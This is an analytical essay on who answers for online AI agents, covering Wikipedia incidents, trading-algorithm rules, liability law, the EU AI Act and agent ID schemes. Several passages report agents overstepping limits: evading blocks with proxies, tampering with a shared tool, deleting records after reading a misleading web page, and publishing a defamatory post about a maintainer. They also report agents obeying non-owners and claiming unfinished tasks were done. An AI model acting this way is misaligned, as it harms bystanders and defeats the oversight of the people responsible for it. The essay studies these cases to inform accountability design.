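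An editor posted the string again, and this time it did nothing. The editor found evidence in the agent's published code that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. If so, the operator was paying attention and able to intervene, but intervened to keep other people from stopping the agent. The strong version of the demand requires a named person who can stop the agent, but that person may not want to.

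The agent then accused the editors of harassment, partly for asking who its operator was. Administrators responded by removing its access to its own discussion page, the last place on Wikipedia where it could write.

Tom was an easy case. ForkLog reports that the administrator who blocked the account considered it lucky that the agent was open about what it was, since other agents' owners have reasons to hide. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and was using residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. An administrator blocked that account too, but a block doesn't stop an operator whom nobody can identify from opening another account for free.

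The community was already arguing about whether its rules covered AI agents. Some editors thought the existing ban on "bot-like editing" applied to agents. Others pointed out that the ban targeted fast, high-volume editing, whereas an agent can work at a human pace.

Later that month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a broader guideline against AI-generated text. The old one had only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that editors may still ask a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content. The guideline also allows machine translation. The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

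Wikipedia already required a human operator for every bot, but the editors evidently didn't think this was enough protection against software that could produce plausible articles around the clock. Their new guideline restricts the text itself, whether or not a human is willing to take responsibility for it.

### When the operator is a company

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported activity by AI agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement. Nobody had sought approval for the activity. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which readers don't normally see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, potentially so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites.

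The sandbox edits may have been less serious than they sound, because the English Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators run a very small number of tests in a sandbox without approval. The policy has no similar exception for tampering with a shared tool.

The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia data service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the foundation was concerned about how much effort it took to uncover the activity, and that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

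Among other things, the foundation asked AI companies to operate systems that website owners "can easily identify". The From header was supposed to make this possible thirty years ago. Wikimedia has since begun asking operators to include contact details in their robots' User-Agent headers, and it can block robots that don't comply. Slides that Wikimedia presented to internet engineers describe plans for tiered access, with limits that it could enforce across all its services.

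### Who is behind a trading algorithm?

Trading algorithms decide when to buy or sell shares and other investments, at what price and in what quantity. They act too fast for anyone to approve each trade, and a mistake can cost other people a lot of money. Regulators have therefore gone further than Wikipedia in specifying which humans should be involved.

Under EU rules that have applied since January 2018, a trading firm has to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. The firm identifies a person by a national identifier, such as a passport number, and an algorithm by a code that it must use consistently. The exchange keeps the details of each order for at least five years.

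If an algorithm both made the decision and carried it out, the record may not identify any person. It does identify the firm, which must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to the trader, trading desk or client responsible for it. A person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm launches or substantially changes it. While the algorithm is running, the "trader in charge" and a separate risk team must both monitor it. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

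This comes close to the strong version of the demand, but the duties are divided. The person who authorised the algorithm may be absent when it fails, and the trader in charge may have had no say in its design. Neither has to approve individual orders.

The UK concentrates on checking the people responsible for trading algorithms. Its certification rules cover staff who approve an algorithm's use or have significant responsibility for monitoring whether it complies with the firm's obligations. At least once a year, the firm must certify that each of them is fit and proper for the job, which includes being honest and competent. The financial regulator can fine them for misconduct or ban them from the industry. One weakness is that an employer checks its own staff and may not want to find fault with a profitable trader. In 2025 the government proposed replacing the statutory certification rules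 with lighter ones.

American rules extend to the people who create the algorithms. Since January 2017, FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, has required people at its member firms to register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithm for trading shares. Anyone who supervises that work day to day must register too. Both groups have to pass a securities trader's exam, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from working for any member firm.

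FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who understood both the trading strategy and the code, but it didn't want to register every programmer. This addresses a common problem in large companies, where the trader knows what the program is supposed to do and the programmer knows what it does, but neither knows enough to spot the difference.

An individual is easiest to punish when an algorithm does exactly what that person asked for. Michael Coscia, a trader in New Jersey, had a programmer write software that placed large orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, and a jury convicted Coscia in 2015. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison. There may be no individual to punish when an algorithm does something that nobody asked for.

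### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In the summer of 2012 it prepared new software for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. A technician had to copy the code onto eight servers but missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

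When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders because the old program could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already traded. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described in its 2013 order several chances Knight had missed to catch the error. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They made things worse by removing the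 new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

Knight answered for the failure as a company. It bore the trading loss, needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days, and merged with a rival less than a year later. It also paid the SEC a $12 million penalty. The SEC charged no individual, and its order didn't name the technician.

That was fair to the technician, who made a simple mistake that a second person could have caught. He could easily have become a moral crumple zone, like the operators in the accidents Elish described. More senior people had much more power to prevent the disaster, because they decided how Knight installed and tested its software. They also escaped personal penalties, though some presumably lost a lot of money on their shares.

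Knight had one named human on file, its chief executive. An SEC rule already required a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls met the regulator's requirements. According to the SEC, Knight's certificate was defective because it stated only that the firm had processes for complying. A proper certificate might have led the chief executive to ask harder questions, but signing one couldn't have stopped the eighth server. The SEC penalised the company for the faulty certificate.

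FINRA's later registration rule covers the people who design and supervise algorithms, so it might not have applied to the Knight technician who copied the files. The later EU rule that someone must authorise each substantial change might have prompted a check of all eight servers. The five-second alert and the ability to cancel every order seem more useful. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, staff who got an alert after five seconds and took a minute to shut everything down would have limited the loss to about $11 million.

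### Gates, logs and the open web

An exchange can enforce its rules because all trading on it goes through approved firms, which it can cut off. Cutting off a firm does the exchange little harm but may leave the firm with no business. The threat of exclusion also works on individuals, because people whom a regulator has barred can't simply take the same job at another firm. American shares trade on many competing exchanges and other venues, but these venues and brokers keep records of orders that the SEC can demand, so investigators could reconstruct Knight's 45 minutes afterwards.

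Wikipedia is more open because anyone can create an account. But it logs every edit publicly under an account name or other identifier, and an editor can usually undo a bad one with a click. Administrators can block an account with little effort. A block hurts a volunteer who has spent ten years building a reputation but hardly affects someone who created an account that morning, so the policy works best on the operators least likely to cause trouble.

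Wikipedia also has enough volunteers to notice trouble, which smaller sites may lack. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it.

No single authority controls access to the open web. A site can block an agent, but the agent can move to another site, and its owner can easily get a new IP address or account. Evidence of what the agent did is scattered across the logs of many sites, whose owners may never compare them. This is why the From header remained a courtesy. Nobody could check the email address in it, and owners lost nothing by leaving it out.

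The bots and trading algorithms also had narrower jobs than AI agents do. A volunteer can approve a bot that archives discussions because she knows what a mistake would look like. It is harder to say what she would be approving if an agent could write articles, book flights and post reviews. Wikipedia and the exchanges can also contain much of the damage by reversing an edit or halting trading, but nobody can restore the two contracts that the roofer lost.

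Still, many sites, including banks and shops, do require an account. They could require an agent to name a responsible person or company before it acts, and several proposed agent identity schemes depend on their doing so. How much this would achieve depends on what identification each site requires. The Lisbon assistant couldn't have joined the travel club without a stored card, and the bank that issued the card knows whose it is. The property company's agent may have needed only an email address to accuse a man of fraud.

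## Whom does the law hold answerable for an online agent today?

The bank can tell whose card the Lisbon assistant used, but that doesn't settle whether the cardholder owes the travel club £960. Most current law attributes an agent's act to a person or company afterwards, without requiring anyone to name a responsible human beforehand. A few newer rules do call for particular humans, but they don't cover most online agents.

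### Contracts that nobody read

The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, drafts model laws that countries can adopt, change or ignore. In July 2024 it adopted one on automated contracting, which it later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what the software did, so the travel club's contract could be valid even though the user never saw it.

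Article 7 then determines whose contract it is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, or have both joined a trading platform with its own rules, that procedure or those rules apply. Companies that trade through software may soon have standard wording to copy. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that the European Law Institute has yet to approve.

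Without an agreed procedure, the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", who may be a human or a company. According to the guide, this should be whoever has the strongest link to the act. A court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person does not have to know about each step the software took, and a surprising result alone does not break the link.

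In the Lisbon case that person is probably the user, who set the goal, supplied the card and got the cheap fare. The travel company is also linked, because it built the service and chose what the assistant could do without asking. But the guide warns against assuming that whoever operates a system is the one using it. The Model Law also leaves open any claim the user may have against the travel company.

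Under Article 8, the travel club could not rely on the contract if the user could not reasonably have expected the assistant to join, and the club knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Countries can leave this article out when they adopt the Model Law. A user with a £400 budget could probably prove the first condition. The second is much harder to prove because the club saw what looked like an ordinary application. It would be easier if the assistant had told the club about the £400 limit when applying.

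American law reached a similar position in 2000 with the federal E-SIGN Act. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual's review at the time, which the law firm Baker McKenzie considers broad enough to cover modern AI agents. A contract made by such a program can be valid as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Almost every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows programs to form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware" of it.

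Under the uniform act, someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives no chance to correct the error can sometimes cancel the transaction. This rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's program, but it does not clearly cover an error by the individual's own AI agent.

E-SIGN doesn't explain when an action is attributable to someone. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to borrow from agency law, the rules about people who act for others. Strictly, these rules don't fit, because a legal agent has to consent to the role and software can't. A court could still ask the same questions:

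- Did the user authorise the act, either expressly or by repeatedly letting the agent do similar things? This is actual authority.
- Did the user give the travel club reason to believe that the agent had permission? This is apparent authority.
- Did the user knowingly accept the benefits afterwards? This is ratification.

The Lisbon user authorised a booking under £400, not a two-year membership. But if the user noticed the membership and then booked another members-only fare, the club could argue that the user had ratified the contract. Frankfurt Kurnit also points out that it is unsettled whether a user has notice of terms that only the agent saw, such as the page that set out the £40 monthly fee.

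### Air Canada's chatbot and California's statute

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

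In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It didn't need to know which employee had installed the chatbot or whether anyone supervised it.

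The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also easy, because the chatbot only gave information, on the company's own site and in the company's name. When an agent moves between other companies' sites for a customer, it is harder to tell whose agent it is.

California has since passed a statute, AB 316, that addresses the kind of argument Air Canada made. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Baker McKenzie explains, defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how much of the fault belongs to others. A careful developer may therefore still win.

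AB 316 also leaves courts to decide how to divide liability among the developer, the deployer and the user, all of whom may be defendants.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court let their discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The "agent" in that theory is the company, which has money and can appear in court. If the theory succeeds, a supplier could not avoid liability simply because its customer was the final user of the tool.

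### Does an agent inherit its user's permission?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have argued for more than a year about whether Amazon customers may send an AI agent to shop on the site for them. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can log into a customer's account, find products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that the company's agents were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

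Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of customers' accounts, finding that it entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a user's permission does not extend to the user's agent, and the website can refuse the agent access. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported eight days later that an appeals court had put the order on hold.

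On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so only the user accessed Amazon. It did not hold that the assistant had inherited the user's permission.

The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The browser runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never connect to Amazon's servers. The judges were also wary of stretching a criminal law, because if Perplexity was trespassing, its customers might be guilty of helping.

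A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's own servers and connects to Amazon from there. That distinction is an odd basis for responsibility, since the maker's software may choose every click in both designs. A software industry group made a related complaint in a brief supporting Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control and left it unclear when an operator answers for its agent.

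The court was deciding only what "access" means in a law against hacking, not who pays for a mistake, which weakens the criticism. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

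The ruling may also leave users more exposed to liability. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what users' legal position is if they, rather than Perplexity, are accessing the site. The court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they had to check their permission to visit every site they use, but he recognises that websites need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic.

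On 10 September, the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, so the August ruling stood, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had just blocked Meta's agent Muse with a pop-up telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. One of Amazon's objections was that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

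Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), updated on 29 November, reports that the case is back in the district court. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity did anything wrong.

### The EU wants a capable human, for some systems

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a designated human with real power. It divides responsibility between the company that makes an AI system (the provider) and the company that uses it (the deployer).

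Article 14 requires providers to design a "high-risk" system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

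Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor these systems, suspend any that seem dangerous, and keep their logs for at least six months.

This is better than only requiring a company to name someone. A shift supervisor who could not refuse a contract, or had never learned how the agent worked, would not satisfy Article 26. But neither article limits how many systems one person can oversee, so a company could still assign a competent person far too many. The Act also doesn't require the company to publish the overseer's name, and its fines apply to companies rather than overseers.

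The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Even then, these duties will not cover most online agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, not on how independently it acts. An agent that ranks job applicants is covered, but the Lisbon assistant and the agent that defamed the roofer probably are not. Some software in the sensitive areas is also exempt if it does only a narrow clerical task. People who use an agent privately do not count as deployers.

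The categories are harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the same program might both book flights and sort CVs. A company that puts such an agent to a high-risk use its maker never intended can take on the maker's duties as well as its own, and a small business might not realise that it has done so.

### Singapore, China and the UK

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies. It advises them to divide responsibility clearly among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and doesn't put one person in charge of each agent. It also advises them to set limits on what an agent can do before launching it, to have a human approve the most consequential steps, such as payments or permanent deletions, and to check from time to time whether this approval still works.

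Chinese law requires some companies to name a responsible person, though the rules predate the widespread use of agents. Since March 2022, many companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the internet regulator and identify a person responsible for each algorithm's security. Rules from 2023 extended this requirement to many generative AI services, which would include some agents. The Cybersecurity Law also makes companies designate someone in charge of security, and officials can fine the managers directly responsible for a serious failure.

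This is the middle version of the demand. It requires a named human, but for each service rather than each running agent. If a million people use the same agent, the regulator may have one name covering all of them. That person may be able to get the software changed, but can't know what any particular user asked it to do.

The UK's Information Commissioner, the regulator that rejected autonomy as an excuse on 8 October 2026, relies on general data protection law. That law puts the main duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. An agent can't be a controller, so a person or organisation behind it must be the controller.

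Some organisations must also appoint a data protection officer and publish the officer's contact details. The officer advises the organisation and monitors what it does, but is not personally responsible for its compliance. People can also ask for human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them, but the law does not require the organisation to name in advance who will intervene.

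### Who owned the agent, and who set it off?

All these rules work best when one party launched, instructed and controlled the agent, but these can be different parties. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a small group of AI agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

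Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners. They disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One agent disabled its own email program while trying to protect a secret, without making sure the secret was gone. So the person who triggered a harmful act was not always the agent's owner, and neither person had made the underlying model.

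Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often such failures happen. The agents also resisted some attempts, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But one convincing example is enough to show that the user may not be the one who caused an agent's act.

### A web page, an agent and three years of receipts

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper uses an AI agent to tidy a café's financial records, which she keeps in online storage. A small software firm built the agent on a large AI company's model. The agent looks up how long the café must keep its receipts and finds a web page that misleads it. It then deletes three years of records, which cost £6,000 to rebuild.

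The café's simplest claim is against the bookkeeper, since she had promised to look after the records. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system would not by itself release her from that promise. She would have to pay the café first and then try to recover the money from the software firm.

The firm's terms may make that difficult. Frankfurt Kurnit expects suppliers to limit their liability by contract and to require customers to keep a "human in the loop". If the bookkeeper accepted such a clause, she agreed to supervise an agent that could delete a folder before she had read the folder's name. The firm could use the clause to argue against her, even though it gave her no more control over the agent. The clause would not stop the café from suing the firm, because the café never agreed to it.

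In California, the café could sue all three parties. None of them could argue that the AI had acted on its own. The software firm might say that nobody could have foreseen this particular page, but that argument looks weak because misleading web pages are a well-known danger for agents. The AI company might reply that the firm should have required confirmation before any deletion. Each defendant could also blame whoever wrote the page.

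If whoever wrote the page meant to cause the deletion, they deserve much of the blame and may have committed a crime. Baker McKenzie reports that in June 2026 the president ordered federal prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking carried out with AI. But the café may never find out who wrote the page. The writer may also be innocent, perhaps someone who posted bad advice about receipts years ago without AI agents in mind.

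The Perplexity ruling doesn't help the café much. If the agent ran on the bookkeeper's laptop, the Ninth Circuit would probably consider her the one who accessed the storage. She had permission to do that, so she is not a hacker. Who should pay for the deletion is a separate question, and the court expressly left questions of that kind open.

The EU's oversight duties would not apply, because bookkeeping isn't on the high-risk list. If the agent had also ranked job applicants for the café, a competent person would have to oversee the ranking, but not the filing, from December 2027. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover destroyed data, except data used for professional purposes. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A family whose photographs the agent had deleted could therefore have a claim under these rules, but the café would not.

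Singapore's guidance recommends human approval before a permanent deletion, which might have prevented the loss. But the bookkeeper might not have read the request, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A recycle bin that kept deleted files for 30 days would have protected the café better, because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

The records probably include the wages of the café's staff, which are personal data under UK law, so destroying them by accident counts as a data breach. The café is likely to be the controller, because the bookkeeper handles the payroll on its instructions. It may have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, even though it had never heard of the agent. In China, the software firm's filing might name an employee responsible for the algorithm's security, but the café would still seek its money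 from a business.

The software firm could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, by building in the recycle bin for all its customers. The bookkeeper is partly to blame because she could have kept a backup. But she is also the one the café knows how to reach, and if she is self-employed, she may have to pay the £6,000 before anyone has decided how much of it the firm owes.

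## How could an agent be traced to a person, and what if it cannot be?

The café knew who its bookkeeper was, so it had someone to ask about the missing records. But when an AI agent attacked a programmer's reputation in February 2026, the programmer did not know whose agent it was.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an account with obvious signs of being an AI agent offered the project a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

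In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. He publicly asked people who ran agents on OpenClaw, the program behind Wikipedia's Tom, to check whether the agent was theirs, but for days nobody claimed it. With a reader's help, he charted the account's activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that no human was typing.

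The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. According to messages Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, then left it running for six days. The agent also switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

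Nobody could verify this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an AI.

Shambaugh had few remedies. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. He published his own account within a day, which he could do because he already understood these agents and had the time. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down. The operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). That may have destroyed the best evidence of who wrote the post. Shambaugh could perhaps have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, hand over the account's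 records, but those might have led only to a throwaway email address.

Somebody chose the agent's instructions, knew about the attack and could have stopped the agent on any of those six days, so this case has no responsibility gap of the kind that worries philosophers. But Shambaugh couldn't find out who that person was.

He contrasts this with a case from the same week, when the news site Ars Technica published quotations from him that an AI tool had invented. The reporter apologised by name, the site admitted the error, and angry readers knew whom to complain to.

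### How an agent ID could work

An agent ID is a verifiable identifier that links an agent's actions to a record of whom it acts for and what it may do. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance, such as one chat session, get its own ID, because many people use the same model at once for different purposes. The ID would lead to information such as whom to contact to shut the instance down.

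*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from "identity binding", which ties the agent to a legally responsible person or company. An ID alone might have shown Shambaugh that the same agent wrote both the attack and the apology, but not who ran the agent.

Suppose the Lisbon user sends out her travel assistant again, this time with an ID. She first proves who she is to a registry, perhaps by signing in through her bank. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design, drawn up at a workshop of 25 specialists, in which the registry then issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a number plate, it doesn't show the airline her name, but the registry can use it to look her up. "Pairwise" usually means that each website gets a different identifier, so the airline and the travel club could not use it to combine their records about her.

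Next she has to authorise the assistant to act for her. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, extends the technology behind "sign in with" buttons to do this. One digital token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. A cryptographic signature lets the airline detect whether anybody has altered the tokens.

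The third token might let the assistant buy flights for up to £400 until Friday, and do nothing else. Most people would rather type "book me a trip to Lisbon", so South and colleagues suggest that software could translate ordinary language into precise permissions for the user to check. Those permissions would need to include more than a spending limit, which alone would not keep the assistant out of the travel club.

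When the assistant tries to pay, the airline checks that the signature is genuine and that the permission covers flights and hasn't expired. The travel club makes the same checks, finds no permission for a subscription and turns the assistant away. A less scrupulous club might skip the checks, since it earns £960 from each new member. But the token would help the user in court, at least where the UN's Model Law applies in full, as evidence that the club should have known she didn't expect the contract.

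The assistant then starts a second agent to compare hotels. It gives the new agent a narrower permission, to search but not pay, and the token records which agent granted that permission. A hotel can follow that chain back to the user. Ideally, no subagent could receive more power than its parent has, and nobody would have to register each one by hand. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

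Chains like this are harder to follow when they cross company boundaries. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current liability rules, including California's AB 316, assume a single agent with a developer, a deployer and a user, but agents from different providers now hire one another. She wants lawmakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise. One company that kept no records could break the chain for everyone after it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that agents can copy themselves, split and merge. If two users' agents merged and then defamed a roofer, a perfect record would lead to both users, and a court would still have to decide which was responsible for the post.

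If the user changes her mind, she revokes the permission. Sites that check with the registry each time will refuse the assistant at once, but a site that relies on the token alone may accept the assistant until the token expires. Short expiry times reduce this problem. But revocation can't undo a purchase the assistant has already made, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also calls for ways to roll back agents' actions.

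The workshop's design reveals the user's name only if something goes seriously wrong. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive records and release them through a legal process.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The centre asked companies how to identify an agent, limit its access, connect it to the human who authorised it and keep reliable logs. The paper concentrated on agents inside organisations, where an employer controls the agents and most of the systems they use. This is a sensible place to start, but Shambaugh's problem came from a stranger's agent on the open internet.

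### Estonia's AI ID codes

Estonia wants to make agent identity part of its national ID system. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent with a code could act for a person, company or organisation within set limits, such as viewing data but not changing it, or spending only up to a certain amount. Without such limits, people may have to give an assistant all their rights and data.

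Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that Estonia's plan for AI agents extends the system Estonians already use to let others act for them. The plan gives agents no rights or legal personhood, although some headlines said it would give bots legal rights. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a related project of RIA, the state's information system authority, sets out similar principles. People must be able to trace an agent's actions to responsible people and organisations, and to withdraw its permissions.

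The plan had shrunk by October. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the draft law would at first let only individuals register an agent, and only one each. Economy minister Liina Vahtras described the code as a way for people to distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. The bill needs parliament's approval to become law.

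Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the October draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents that was about as strong as a national ID card. Otherwise, people who gave broad powers to a weakly protected agent could make the whole system less safe. This seems right, since a code that anyone can copy into a form is not much better than the email address in a web robot's From header.

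The government has also left the question of liability open. One proposal would make a natural person each agent's "identity anchor" and liable for it, but the June announcement did not go that far. Michal said it must be clear who is "ultimately responsible", but ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* points out that he gave no rule for deciding this and no starting date.

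A human anchor would be easy for a victim to find. But if that person were liable for everything the agent did, she would also pay for mistakes that only the agent's maker could have prevented. The freelance bookkeeper would owe the café £6,000 even if the software firm had released an agent that deleted files without confirmation.

Businesses already differ on who should pay for an agent's mistakes. ComplexDiscovery reports that the retailer Target treats a purchase by a customer's authorised agent as authorised by the customer, while American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. Both companies could use an ID code to find out whose agent bought the wrong television, but the code would not settle who should pay for it.

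### Privacy, theft and people paid to sign

Some people have good reasons to use an agent anonymously. A nurse might use one to collect public evidence of fraud at her hospital, and a registry that linked it to her would put her in danger. Keeping her name with a neutral third party helps only if that party has good security and the courts refuse weak requests to reveal it. In a country where judges do what the government tells them, this arrangement offers little protection.

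Hadfield and colleagues offer a better safeguard, which is to let websites ask for no ID when little is at stake, so that there is no record to leak. They also recognise that an ID system can burden people who have no agent, because a website that wants to identify agents may make everyone else prove they are human.

A valid ID can also point to the wrong person. A thief might steal an agent's credentials, or a malicious web page might trick the agent into misusing them. Every signature would then be genuine but would identify the victim of the attack. Investigators should therefore treat the registered person as somebody to question, much as British police can require a car's keeper to say who was driving. The agent's logs would need to be good enough for that person to answer.

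Criminals could rent an ID instead of stealing one. Some people already let criminals move money through their bank accounts for a fee, and a similar market could develop for agent IDs. The person on file would be real, and might have passed every identity check, but would know nothing about the agent.

Estonia's limit of one agent per person would make it more expensive to use paid fronts, since a fraudster who wanted a thousand agents would need a thousand people to sign for them. But it would also stop honest people from registering a second agent. Compulsory insurance might work better for large fleets, because an insurer has money to compensate victims, which a paid front usually doesn't, and has a reason to ask why one student is running a thousand agents.

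### Will anyone use the IDs?

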